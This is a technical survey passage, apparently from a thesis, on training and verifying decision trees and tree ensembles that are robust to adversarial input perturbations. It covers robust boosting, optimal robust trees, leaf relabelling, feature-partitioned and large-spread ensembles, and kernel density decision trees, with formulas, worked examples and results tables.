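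G(x, y) = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·F(x + δ)

As explained earlier, the stumps that test feature k combine into one step function g_k, and under L∞ the attacker can choose each feature's value separately:

G(x, y) = Σ_k [ min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of y·g_k(x_k + δ_k) ]

Each minimum is easy to find because a step function takes only a few values within the allowed interval. Sorting the thresholds and adding up the stumps' scores from left to right gives all these values. For T stumps, this takes O(T log T) time per input.

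For example, the three incompatible stumps from earlier predict B when x1 is above 0.5, when x1 is below 0.3, and when x2 is above 0.4, respectively. A vote for A scores +1 and a vote for B scores −1. The input (0.45, 0.2) has the label A, and ε is 0.17. The two stumps on x1 add up to 2 between 0.3 and 0.5 and to 0 on either side, so their minimum is 0. The stump on x2 stays at 1 because x2 cannot rise above 0.37. Therefore G = 0 + 1 = 1, and the input is robust. Minimizing each stump separately would give −1 and fail to certify the input, as before.

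Andriushchenko and Hein train with the exponential loss, exp(−y·F(x)). The loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst-case loss is exp(−G). In the example it is about 0.37, compared with 0.05 without an attack.

Boosting then has to find the next stump. Suppose it adds w_l to the score everywhere and a further w_r when x_j is at least b. Only the minimum for feature j changes. Let h_l be the lowest value of y·g_j that the attacker can reach to the left of b, and h_r the lowest value at or to the right of b. If the attacker can reach both sides, the new minimum for this feature is

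y·w_l + min{ h_l, h_r + y·w_r }

and otherwise only the reachable side counts. This is a minimum of linear functions of w_l and w_r, so it is concave, which makes the worst-case loss convex. A numerical search can therefore find the best w_l and w_r for each threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein try thresholds just outside the two ends of each training point's interval, x_j − ε and x_j + ε. If neighbouring thresholds tie, they choose the middle of the tied range, which leaves the most room around the data.

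For n training points, this takes time of order n²·T log T per feature. Each new stump is the best single addition to the ensemble on the training data, but the finished ensemble may not be the best possible one because boosting never revises earlier stumps.

### A bound for deeper trees

This separation fails once a tree tests two features on the same path. In the three-leaf example tree, raising x2 past 0.3 changes the prediction only if x1 is at most 0.5. The attacker's best value for one feature then depends on the value of the other, and finding the exact minimum for an ensemble is NP-hard.

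For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the tree-by-tree minimum that was too pessimistic for the three stumps:

G(x, y) ≥ Σ_t [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·f_t(x + δ) ]

Here f_t is the score of tree t. A positive sum certifies robustness, and any other result is inconclusive. Because the sum never exceeds the true minimum, substituting it into the loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and training minimizes that bound.

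Each new tree grows one split at a time. A training point that can reach both sides of a split goes to both children, so later splits on either side take it into account. But when a point is in several branches, a split that lowers the loss in one branch can raise it for the whole tree. The method therefore prunes the finished tree from the leaves upward, using the bound for the whole ensemble. In the extreme case, pruning leaves only the root split, and a single stump is certain to lower the bound, so every new tree reduces the bound on the training loss. The running time grows as n² for n training points, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

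The table shows adversarial accuracy on test data for boosted trees of depth 4, calculated with an integer program. The adversarial-boosting column uses an L∞ attack instead of the L0 attack of Kantchelian and colleagues. The last column gives the certified accuracy of the bound-trained models.

| Data set | L∞ radius | Ordinary | Adversarial boosting | Four-case method | Trained on the bound | Certified |
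|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Cod-rna | 0.025 | 62.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| Digits, 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 9.3% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 0.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
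| Road signs, 100 or roadworks | 8/255 | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Road signs, 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 68.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.1% | 78.6% |

Training on the bound gave the highest adversarial accuracy on all eight data sets. On the first road-sign task, adversarial boosting and the four-case method produced less robust models than ordinary training. Training on the bound usually lowered ordinary accuracy a little, for example from 96.6% to 93.1% on cod-rna and from 77.3% to 72.7% on diabetes.

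The bound can be loose for models that weren't trained on it. On the ordinary 2-or-6 model, it certified none of the test images, although 10.4% were robust. It is nearly exact for models trained on it, because this training favours models for which the bound is tight. Similarly, training stumps on the bound gave nearly the same adversarial accuracy as training them on the exact loss, and took about a quarter of the time.

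The thresholds help explain the results on digits. More than 80% of the pixels are 0 or 1, and a change of up to 0.3 can move them only as far as 0.3 or 0.7. The robust 2-or-6 model places almost all its thresholds between those values, so an attacker cannot push a black or white pixel across them. The ordinary and adversarially trained models often split close to 0 or 1.

For problems with more than two classes, Andriushchenko and Hein train one ensemble per class to separate it from the rest. Certified accuracy was 87.5% on all ten digits at radius 0.3, 76.8% on fashion images at 0.1, and 25.3% on CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255.

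### Optimal trees of a fixed depth

Growing a tree greedily can fail completely if no single split helps. Suppose the label is B when exactly one of x1 and x2 is above 0.5, and the points are spread evenly over the four quarters. Any first split leaves an even mix of labels on both sides, even though two levels of splits separate the classes. Vos and Verwer show that neither GROOT nor TREANT finds a good split on such data at radius 0.1.

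Their alternative, ROCT (Robust Optimal Classification Trees), chooses all the splits and leaf labels at once. A tree misclassifies a point under attack exactly when the point can reach at least one leaf with the wrong label. The solver therefore does not need to search for an attack on every candidate tree. It only has to keep track of which leaves each point can reach, using these variables:

- for each node, the feature it tests and its threshold;
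- for each point and node, one variable that must be 1 if the point can go left and another that must be 1 if it can go right;
- for each leaf, a label;
- for each point, an error variable that must be 1 if the point can follow every branch to a leaf with the wrong label.

The objective is to minimize the number of errors. In the earlier six-point example, the points at 3 and 3.2 can each end up on either side of a threshold of 3.1, so ROCT counts two errors there. It counts one at a threshold of 4.1, which is the minimum.

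Vos and Verwer solve the problem as a mixed-integer linear program or as a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy some true-or-false statements and satisfies as many of the others as it can. Here, the required statements are the rules about splits and paths, and the others state, for each point, that it is not an error.

If ROCT's solver finishes, no tree of the same depth makes fewer errors under attack on the training data than the tree it returns. Vos and Verwer could prove this only up to depth 2 for most of their data sets, and up to depth 4 for some. The problem also grows with the number of distinct feature values. They expect ROCT to be useful for up to a few thousand points and tens of features.

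Most of the solvers can also stop early and return the best tree found so far, without proving it optimal. The best version was an integer program that started from a GROOT tree, in a comparison that allowed 30 minutes of training and used eight data sets at three radii each. It averaged 73.5% adversarial accuracy on test data, and the eight methods compared averaged from 69.2% to 73.5%. Time-outs lowered some of these scores, including TREANT's.

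Where the solver proved optimality, all but one of the greedily trained GROOT trees reached at least 92% of the best possible adversarial accuracy on the training data, and the exception reached about 87%. Greedy training therefore seems to lose little accuracy on ordinary data sets at these shallow depths.

### Faster search for optimal robust trees

For ordinary trees, some of the fastest optimal methods use dynamic programming. Once the root split is fixed, the left and right subtrees are separate problems, so the algorithm can solve each one, store the answer and reuse it. The subtrees are no longer separate when an attacker can move points across the split. If a point can reach both subtrees and the left one misclassifies it, the number of errors is the same whether or not the right one misclassifies it too. The best right subtree therefore depends on the left one.

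For this reason, Demirören's bachelor's thesis, *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees* (2025), rules out dynamic programming and stored subtree solutions for this problem. One could store a separate solution for every set of shared points that the other subtree has already misclassified, but the number of these sets grows exponentially.

Demirören's algorithm, RobTree, uses branch and bound instead, and three results reduce the search:

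- Only the upper end of each point's perturbation range has to serve as a candidate threshold. This halves the number that ROCT considers.
- Moving a threshold to the next candidate can remove at most one error. If the best tree with a given threshold makes 40 errors and the search has already found a tree with 30, it can skip the next ten candidates.
- To bound the errors for a whole range of root thresholds, the algorithm ignores the points inside the range and solves the two sides separately. If the total is already too high, it discards the range.

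Demirören reports that RobTree is up to two orders of magnitude faster than ROCT at depth 2. The implementation stops at that depth, although the approach could extend to deeper trees.

### Shifts that share one budget

An L∞ radius lets every point move by the full amount at once. This may be too pessimistic if the concern is a change in how people collect the data, such as new wording in a survey. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, give the whole data set a single budget. Their features take whole-number or categorical values. If ξ_if is the change to feature f of point i, the allowed shifts satisfy

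Σ_i Σ_f γ_if · |ξ_if| ≤ C

where γ_if is the cost of changing the value by one unit and C is the total budget. Training looks for the tree of a given depth that classifies the most points correctly under the worst of these shifts.

The costs come from assumed probabilities. For each value, the user states the probability ρ that it stays the same. The model then gives a change of size k the probability ρ(1 − ρ)^k, with both directions equally likely. A shift belongs to the allowed set if it is at least λⁿ times as likely as no shift at all, where n is the number of points and λ is between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns this rule into the budget above, with

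γ = ln(1 / (1 − ρ)) and C = n · ln(1 / λ)

Suppose ρ is 0.8 for every value, λ is 0.85, and there are 100 points. Each unit of change then uses about 1.61 of a budget of about 16.3, so the set allows ten units of change in the whole data set. Under the assumed distribution, however, a single feature would change by about 25 units across the 100 points, so a typical shift falls outside the allowed set. λ therefore sets the amount of robustness, and users can choose it by cross-validation, but it is not the probability that the set contains the real shift.

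The algorithm proposes a tree and finds the worst shift for it. For every correctly classified point, it calculates the smallest change that would move the point to a leaf with the wrong label. It then allocates the budget to the points that need the smallest changes first, which maximizes the number of errors because each error counts equally. The resulting shift becomes a new constraint, and the solver continues until no shift gives a lower accuracy than it has calculated.

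Justin and colleagues contrast their objective with that of Bertsimas and colleagues (2019), who require the prediction for every training point to stay the same under all allowed changes. In one example with nine points and a single feature, each point can move by 1. A tree that predicts class 1 from 6 upwards misclassifies two points in the worst case, those at 5 and 6. This tree breaks the constant-prediction rule because the prediction at 5 can change. The best tree that satisfies the rule predicts class 1 from 2 upwards and misclassifies the points at 3, 4 and 5 even when no point moves. As the allowed changes grow, eventually only a tree with no splits satisfies the rule.

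Justin and colleagues tested their trees on 12 data sets at depths 2 to 5, with 5,000 randomly shifted test sets for each experiment. The robust trees improved the lowest accuracy across these test sets by up to 12.48% and the average accuracy by up to 4.85%, compared with an ordinary optimal tree. The gains were similar when the real probabilities differed somewhat from the assumed ones.

The best results came from values of λ between 0.75 and 0.9. In that range, the robust trees were on average 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate when no shift occurred. This makes them a poor choice unless a shift is likely or the worst outcomes matter most. At λ = 0.5, the median tree had no splits. The solver also could not finish many of the problems. For 32 of the 192 at λ = 0.85, its best tree and its bound were still more than 50% apart after two hours.

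### Relabelling leaves

Choosing only a tree's leaf labels is much easier than choosing its thresholds and labels together, which takes a lot of computation. *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) takes a trained two-class tree, keeps its splits, and finds the leaf labels that maximize adversarial accuracy on the training data.

Two points with different labels cannot both be robust if an attacker can move them into the same leaf. The method connects every such pair in a graph, even if their perturbation boxes do not overlap. It then uses matching, as in the earlier upper bound on adversarial accuracy, to find in polynomial time the smallest set of points whose removal breaks all the connections. No two remaining points with different labels can reach the same leaf, so the method can give each leaf the label of the remaining points that can reach it.

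Relabelling helps most with narrow leaves. If a narrow leaf contains one B point and an attacker can move ten A points into it, changing its label to A misclassifies the B point but can make the ten A points robust. Relabelling cannot fix a badly placed threshold, however. At L∞ radius 0.12, the three-leaf example tree has an adversarial accuracy of 62.5% on its eight training points. No relabelling improves on that, but moving the thresholds raises it to 87.5%. Labelling every leaf B also scores 62.5%, so it ties with the original labelling under the method's criterion, even though the original gives 100% accuracy without an attack.

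Vos and Verwer tested the method on ten data sets with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the average adversarial accuracy over these data sets.

| Model | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, depth 5 | 62.8% | 74.8% |
| GROOT tree, depth 5 | 76.1% | 77.8% |
| Gradient boosting | 55.7% | 75.0% |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 76.0% |
| GROOT forest | 73.7% | 79.9% |

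Some of the gains for ensembles come from models whose predictions hardly depend on the features. On a biodegradation data set, relabelling raised the ordinary forest's adversarial accuracy from 17.3% to 66.3%, but its accuracy without an attack fell from 86.8% to the same 66.3%, about what always predicting the majority class would achieve. The relabelled GROOT forest did better on this data set, with 78.1% under attack. On wine, the relabelled ordinary forest scored 48.2% under attack, while always predicting the majority class would score about 63%. The theorem covers single trees, so relabelling the trees of a forest does not guarantee the best combined vote.

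Relabelling a single tree takes seconds. Vos and Verwer also used the size of the matching to choose splits during training. This took more than an hour on 2,000 points and produced trees about as robust as relabelled GROOT trees.

They also compared relabelling with removing conflicting points from the data before ordinary training. The resulting trees were often still fragile, because ordinary training can place thresholds right next to the points that remain. On the biodegradation data, such a tree had 26.2% adversarial accuracy, compared with 66.1% for a relabelled tree.

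### Genetic search with a verifier

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, search over whole trees without trying to prove that the result is optimal. Their tool, Meta-Silvae, keeps a population of trees and scores each one by

w_a · accuracy + w_s · stability

where the weights w_a and w_s are set by the user. Stability is the share of training inputs whose prediction no allowed change can alter, whether or not the prediction is correct. A verifier called Silva calculates it by finding every leaf that each input can reach. For L∞ changes to a single tree, the result is exact.

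The search starts with trees that consist of a single leaf and then repeats these steps:

1. Copy the best tree into the next population unchanged.
2. Pick two parent trees at random, favouring those with higher scores.
3. Replace a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree of the other, and remove any branches that no input can reach.
4. Sometimes mutate the result by growing or pruning it.
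5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the new population is full.

Copying the best tree keeps the top score from falling. A tree with no splits is always perfectly stable, so accuracy needs enough weight to make splitting worthwhile. In an example with 100 points and two features, Ranzato and Zanella gave accuracy a weight of 90%. The genetic tree and an ordinary one both classified every point correctly, but under changes of up to 2%, the genetic tree was robust on 94% of the points and the ordinary one on 87%.

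Meta-Silvae combines several such trees into a forest. Ranzato and Zanella report that these forests were on average 3.4 times as robust as ordinary random forests, an increase of 54.3 percentage points, and lost 1.8 points of accuracy.

### Guarantees for training data and new inputs

The table compares what each method guarantees about the training data with what a user can check for a new input.

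| Method | Training data | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial boosting | No guarantee beyond the attacks tried | Exact check can be very slow; fast bounds may be loose |
| Robust boosted stumps | Exact worst-case loss; each stump is the best single addition | Fast exact check under L∞ |
| Robust boosted trees | Bound on the worst-case loss falls with each tree | Fast certificate, which can miss robust inputs |
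| ROCT and RobTree | Fewest errors under attack at the given depth, if the search finishes | Fast exact check |
| Shared-budget trees | Most correct predictions under the worst allowed shift, if the solver finishes | Exact cost of the cheapest flip |
| Relabelling | Best labels for one tree's existing splits | Fast exact check for one tree |
| Meta-Silvae | Exact stability of each tree, but no proof that a better tree does not exist | Fast exact check for one tree |

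A check can prove that no allowed change to a new input alters the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. Estimating how often predictions are both correct and robust requires labelled test data.

None of the training guarantees automatically holds on such data. Relabelling can never lower a single tree's adversarial accuracy on the training set, but on the ionosphere test data the average for GROOT trees fell from 89.2% to 88.9% after relabelling. An optimal tree can fit chance patterns in its training sample, so Vos and Verwer choose the depth of ROCT trees by cross-validation. The shared-budget guarantee is harder still to apply to one new person's survey answers, because the budget limits the total change across the training set without separately limiting the change for each person.

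## Ensembles designed for fast robustness checks

Robust training makes thresholds harder to exploit, but exact verification of the ensemble is still NP-complete in general. Another approach restricts the ensemble during training so that its trees cannot interact in the ways that make verification hard. It can constrain which features each tree uses or how far apart different trees' thresholds are.

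### Giving each tree its own features

Suppose seven trees vote on a label, no two trees share a feature, and an attacker can change any two features by any amount (b = 2 under L0). Each changed feature affects at most one tree, so at most two votes change. If six trees are correct before the attack, at least four are still correct afterwards, which is a majority. If only five are correct, the attack could leave three correct votes and change the result.

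*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea with the Feature Partitioned Forest (FPF). To defend against changes to b features, FPF randomly divides the features into 2b + 1 groups of nearly equal size and trains one tree on each. At least b + 1 votes then stay the same under any such attack. Calzavara and colleagues call such a forest robust, but the unchanged votes may be wrong. With five groups and b = 2, counting votes alone guarantees a correct majority under attack only if all five trees were correct before it.

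A single random division may separate features that are only useful together, so FPF repeats the process for R rounds. It keeps a round only if that round's trees are more accurate than always predicting the majority class. The finished forest has R(2b + 1) trees, and an attacker can affect at most Rb of them.

Using more groups than the attacker's budget requires lets the forest tolerate more wrong trees. Twenty rounds of five groups produce 100 trees. Changing two features can affect 40 of them, so 91 must be correct before the attack to guarantee a majority. Eleven rounds of nine groups produce 99 trees. Changing two features can affect only 22 of these, so 72 correct trees are enough.

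### Counting the votes an attacker can reach

These counts assume that a tree's vote is lost whenever the tree contains a changed feature. But for a given input, a vote can change only if the attacker changes a feature tested on that input's path. The FPF certificate uses this fact:

1. Count the trees that are already wrong, and assume they stay wrong.
2. For each feature, count the correct trees whose path could change if the feature rose, and those whose path could change if it fell. Keep the larger count, since a feature cannot move both ways at once.
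3. Add the b largest counts to the number of wrong trees. If the total is less than half the forest, the input is robust.

Of the three incompatible stumps from earlier, raising x1 can flip one and lowering it can flip another, so the count for x1 is 1. The count for x2 is also 1. All three stumps are correct at (0.45, 0.2), so no change to a single feature can overturn the vote.

Step 3 counts a tree twice if its path tests two of the chosen features. A slower version avoids this by checking every set of b features and counting each affected tree once. Both versions assume that changing a tested feature always flips the tree's vote, so they can fail to certify robust inputs but never certify a fragile one. A brute-force search over the thresholds can determine whether the remaining inputs are robust.

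The bounds were close to the true values on breast-cancer data when the forest had enough groups. With five groups and two changed features, adversarial accuracy was 87.0%, of which the fast certificate proved 82.0% and the slow one 83.5%. With 11 groups, both proved 89.2%, and the true value was 90.0%. With three groups, two features can affect two-thirds of the trees, so the certificates proved nothing, although the true value was 67.0%.

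The table compares FPF with an ordinary random forest and a forest in which each tree uses a random 20% of the features. Each cell gives the accuracy when an attacker can change zero, one or two features.

| Data set | Ordinary forest | Random feature subsets | FPF with 11 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96%, 91%, 80% | 96%, 92%, 87% | 95%, 93%, 90% |
| Spam | 96%, 58%, 18% | 90%, 82%, 70% | 86%, 83%, 77% |
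| Wine | 98%, 87%, 15% | 97%, 92%, 71% | 95%, 92%, 79% |

FPF's advantage over random subsets is negligible for one changed feature and clearer for two. The comparison with the ordinary forest is less controlled, because its trees could grow without limit while the others had at most eight leaves. The wine result is also weak evidence. Always predicting the majority class would score about 73%, and on a test set of about 59 inputs, FPF's 79% is only three or four more correct predictions than that.

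With more groups, each tree has fewer features. On the spam data, accuracy without an attack fell from 93% with three groups to 86% with 11. Wine has only 13 features, so with 11 groups most trees use only one. Data with many useful features can support a much larger budget. On pairs of handwritten digits, Calzavara and colleagues could certify reasonable accuracy even with more than 20 changed pixels.

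The vote count gives no protection under L∞, where a small change to every feature can affect every tree at once, so FPF is poorly suited to measurement noise that affects all the features.

### Keeping thresholds apart

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* proposes a restriction that lets trees share features. Verifiable learning means restricting training to a class of models chosen because they are quick to verify. The paper uses large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2r apart, where r is the perturbation radius.

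A feature with value x can move only between x − r and x + r. That interval has length 2r, so it cannot contain thresholds from two different trees. For any given input, moving any one feature can therefore affect at most one tree.

This allows the trees to be analysed separately. Any attack on the ensemble splits into one change per tree, and these changes use different features. Conversely, an attacker can combine the smallest changes that flip individual trees, because none of them crosses a threshold in another tree. The analysis then only has to check whether the combined change is within the radius.

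The condition rules out the incompatible stumps at the radius of 0.17 used earlier. Their thresholds on x1 are 0.3 and 0.5, so they are large-spread only for radii below 0.1.

Under L0, a changed feature can move any distance, so no gap is wide enough and trees cannot share any features. A single FPF round meets this requirement, but a forest with several rounds does not, because each round reuses the features.

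### Checking a majority vote

For m trees with equal votes, where m is odd, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change within the radius that leads to a leaf with the wrong label. If the tree is already wrong, this is zero.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have such a change, the input is robust.
3. Otherwise, take the (m + 1)/2 smallest changes and calculate their combined size. The input is robust only if this exceeds the radius.

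Because the changes use different features, their combined size is the largest individual size under L∞, the sum of the sizes under L0 and L1, and the square root of the sum of their squares under L2. Suppose three trees all classify an input correctly, and flipping their predictions takes changes of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06, each to a different feature. An attacker must flip two trees to change the majority vote, so the smallest successful change is 0.04 under L∞, 0.05 under L2 and 0.07 under L1. At radius 0.06, the input is robust under L1 but not under L2 or L∞.

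Every vote counts equally, so the attacker's best strategy is to target the trees that are easiest to flip. The check is exact for all these norms and runs in O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes.

### Checking boosted scores

In a boosted ensemble, a tree that is hard to attack may contribute much more to the score than one that is easy to attack. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* gives each reachable leaf a gain, which is how far it moves the score towards the wrong label, and calculates the size of the change needed to reach it. The attacker chooses at most one new leaf per tree to maximize the total gain within the radius.

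Under L∞, the norm of the combined perturbation is the largest of the individual norms, so in a large-spread ensemble the attacker can reach a chosen leaf in every tree at once if each leaf is reachable on its own. The algorithm adds up the attacker's highest gain in each tree and checks whether the total flips the prediction, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes. This sum is exact under the large-spread condition, but only a bound for ordinary ensembles.

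Under L1 and L2, the trees compete for a shared budget, as in the knapsack problem. Exact verification remains NP-hard, because stumps on separate features already satisfy the large-spread condition at any radius. The algorithm fills in a table instead. If M(i, q) is the highest gain from the first i trees with budget q, then

M(i, q) = max{ M(i − 1, q), max over leaves of [ M(i − 1, q − cost) + gain ] }

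where the second term includes only the leaves of tree i that cost at most q. For L2, the costs and the budget are squared distances.

The table needs whole numbers, so the algorithm multiplies the perturbation sizes by a power of ten. The earlier stumps add 0.6, 0.6 and 1.1 to a score of −1 at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25. For the L1 norm, multiplying by 100 turns these distances into 10, 10 and 25. The highest gain is 0.6 with a budget of 19 and 1.2 with a budget of 20, which raises the score above 0, so the prediction flips at an L1 distance of 0.2.

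Under L1, each extra decimal place of precision makes the table about ten times larger. Rounding perturbation sizes down and the budget up keeps the table small. Any input certified this way is still robust, but some robust inputs may not be certified.

The paper's theorem also lists L0 as NP-hard, but this seems to overstate the difficulty. L0 costs are already whole numbers, and the budget never needs to exceed the number of features in the ensemble, so the table's size is polynomial in the size of the model.

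### Training large-spread ensembles

Ordinary forests rarely satisfy the condition. In preliminary experiments for *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, every pair of trees from an ordinary forest had thresholds too close together. The paper's training method therefore starts with up to six times as many trees as it needs and repeatedly adds the one that conflicts with the chosen trees on the fewest features. It then pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts, and discards the tree if conflicts remain after a set number of attempts. Larger ensembles are easier to build if separate groups of trees use different features, as in FPF.

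The boosted version changes the LightGBM training package so that, once a tree uses a threshold, later trees cannot use one within 2r of it on the same feature. This works better than moving thresholds after training, because each new tree can choose the best of the remaining thresholds and correct earlier errors. On the Webspam data, with 101 trees and an L∞ radius of 0.0006, the voting ensemble had 85% accuracy and 82% adversarial accuracy, while the boosted one had 97% and 96%.

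### Accuracy, robustness and speed

The table compares ordinary and large-spread boosted ensembles at the largest radius tested for each norm. The digits are 2s and 6s, and the fashion images are T-shirts and dresses. The verifiers for ordinary ensembles had ten seconds per input and did not always finish, so some of their results are ranges.

| Data set | Norm and radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary | Adversarial accuracy, large-spread |
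|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | L∞, 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Fashion | L0, 3 | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Fashion | L1, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| Digits | L∞, 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| Digits | L0, 3 | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| Digits | L1, 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% |
| Webspam | L∞, 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
| Webspam | L0, 3 | 99% | 96% | not available | 79% |
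| Webspam | L1, 0.004 | 99% | 96% | not available | 89% |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy under L∞ and reduced it by at most three percentage points under the other norms. Its effect on robustness is less clear. The large-spread model was certainly more robust on digits under L∞ and L0, but less robust on fashion images under L1. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* attributes such losses to the large-spread model being noticeably smaller than the ordinary one.

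The main benefit of large-spread ensembles is that every robustness check is exact and takes seconds. For 500 fashion images at radius 0.015, the check took 4 seconds, while Silva, the verifier described earlier, took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary model of the same size. On Webspam at radius 0.0008, the times were 4 and 2,142 seconds. The advantage depends on the data, since Silva was just as fast on digits, and at the smallest radius it took 1 second while the large-spread check took 13. Unlike most certificates obtained by averaging predictions over random noise, the large-spread results hold with certainty.

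The method can also limit changes in the score. On two sets of Twitter spam data, large-spread models were at most two percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. For every test input, the check proved three security properties, including a limit on how much the score can change when a spammer alters one easy-to-change feature by any amount. Checking each property on a whole test set took at most 12 seconds.

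### How the price grows with the radius

If a feature runs from 0 to 1, the number of trees that can split on it is less than

1 + 1 / (2r)

This allows up to 34 trees at r = 0.015 and 17 at r = 0.03, but only two at r = 0.3. The limit is tighter when the useful thresholds lie close together. For example, some important Webspam features are nearly always close to zero, so separating their thresholds can remove much of their information.

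The loss of accuracy is clearest in the voting ensembles. On Webspam, an ordinary forest of 101 trees had 94% accuracy. The large-spread version had 91% at radius 0.0002, 89% at 0.0004 and 85% at 0.0006, and took half an hour to train at the largest radius. On a malware data set, accuracy fell from 98% to 89% even at the smallest radius, partly because the large-spread model relied less on a few informative numerical features.

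The L∞ radii in these experiments are small. The bound-trained boosted trees described earlier had 96.2% adversarial accuracy on the same pair of digits at radius 0.3, ten times the largest radius in the table. Large-spread training is therefore not a substitute for robust training. Combining the two might help, but at radius 0.3 at most two trees could use each pixel.

The training radius also limits how large a radius can later be checked quickly and exactly. An ensemble with threshold gaps just over 0.03 allows fast exact checks up to radius 0.015. Beyond that, changing one feature may cross thresholds in several trees, and exact verification requires the slower general methods.

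## Kernel density decision trees and noisy features

A kernel density decision tree (KDDT) is trained by replacing each observation with a small probability distribution around the observed value and looking for thresholds that work well on average over those distributions. Robust training, by contrast, usually prepares a tree for the worst change within a radius. Good, Miller and Dubrawski introduced KDDTs in 2022 at the AAAI Spring Symposium on AI Engineering, and Good develops them further in the thesis.

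### Replacing each point with a distribution

CART treats a training value of 0.45 as exact, whereas a KDDT might treat it as equally likely to be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.55. This distribution is what Good calls a kernel, and its width is the bandwidth. The example uses a box kernel with a half-width of 0.1. A Gaussian kernel would give more weight to values near 0.45, and a kernel with no width makes the KDDT an ordinary CART tree.

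The word "kernel" comes from kernel density estimation, which estimates the distribution behind a sample by placing a kernel on every point and averaging them. KDDTs do not use kernels in the sense of support vector machines, where a kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, in place of an inner product in a higher-dimensional space.

For a tree h and training points x_i with labels y_i, the smoothed risk is

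R_k(h) = (1/n) Σ_i ∫ ℓ(h(z), y_i) k(z; x_i) dz

Here k(z; x_i) is the kernel around x_i, and ℓ is the loss on one point. The integral averages the loss over the positions z where the point might have been, while its label stays the same. A KDDT calculates these averages directly and produces the same tree that CART would if it trained on an unlimited number of copies drawn at random from the kernels. Good also proves that Gini impurity, measured on the blurred data, is equivalent to the smoothed risk under squared error, so choosing splits by Gini impurity is a greedy search for a tree that minimizes this risk.

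*Retrofitting Decision Tree Classifiers Using Kernel Density Estimation* combines trees with density estimates differently from a KDDT. It uses a decision tree to find the relevant structure and then fits local density estimates within it to get smooth class probabilities, whereas a KDDT uses the density estimate to determine the splits.

### Sending an input down both branches

Suppose a split has a threshold of 0.5 and an input has a value of 0.45. With a box kernel of half-width 0.1, the possible values run from 0.35 to 0.55. Three quarters of that interval lies at or below 0.5, so the split sends 75% of the input left and 25% right.

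For a whole tree, the membership of an input in a leaf box is the probability that its kernel assigns to that box. If leaf box i runs from l_j to u_j on feature j, the membership is

μ_i(x) = Π_j [ K_j(u_j; x) − K_j(l_j; x) ]

where K_j(t; x) is the probability that feature j is at most t. The formula multiplies one-dimensional probabilities because Good assumes that the kernel treats the features as independent. The smoothed prediction is the sum of the leaf values v_i, weighted by membership:

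f(x) = Σ_i μ_i(x) v_i

Take the input (0.45, 0.2) in the three-leaf example tree, with a half-width of 0.15 for both features. The probability that x1 is at most 0.5 is 2/3, and the probability that x2 is at most 0.3 is 5/6. The memberships are therefore:

- A box: 2/3 × 5/6 ≈ 0.556;
- upper B box: 2/3 × 1/6 ≈ 0.111;
- right-hand B box: 1/3 ≈ 0.333.

That tree has pure leaves, and its smoothed prediction gives A a score of 55.6%. This is also the probability that the ordinary tree would predict A if uniform noise of up to 0.15 were added to each feature. Schweimer and Scher calculate this kind of quantity.

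Training uses the same memberships to set each leaf's value, which is the average label of the training points, weighted by each point's membership in that leaf.

Many other soft trees use a fixed curve, such as a sigmoid, to divide each input between the two sides of a split. Repeating a split can then make a leaf purer without adding a new threshold. For example, if a soft split at 0.5 sends 75% of a class A point at 0.45 and 25% of a class B point at 0.55 to the left, the left side is 75% A. Repeating the same split there produces a left leaf that is 90% A. In a KDDT, the first split cuts each kernel at 0.5, so everything in the left child already lies at or below 0.5 and a second split there changes nothing. Good, Kovach and colleagues, in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, count this as an advantage of the kernel representation, because redundant splits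 can make a soft tree larger than necessary.

### A finite list of thresholds

CART needs to try only one threshold between each pair of neighbouring training values. With kernels, the split score can change continuously as the threshold moves through a point's distribution, so there are infinitely many thresholds to compare.

Good solves this by requiring piecewise-constant kernels for training. A box kernel is constant inside its interval and zero outside it. As the threshold moves between two neighbouring box edges, the share of each point on the left changes at a constant rate. Gini impurity and entropy are concave, so the total impurity between the two edges is lowest at one of them. The best threshold is therefore always at a box edge, and n points give at most 2n candidates per feature. The algorithm goes through the candidates in order and updates running totals for the two sides.

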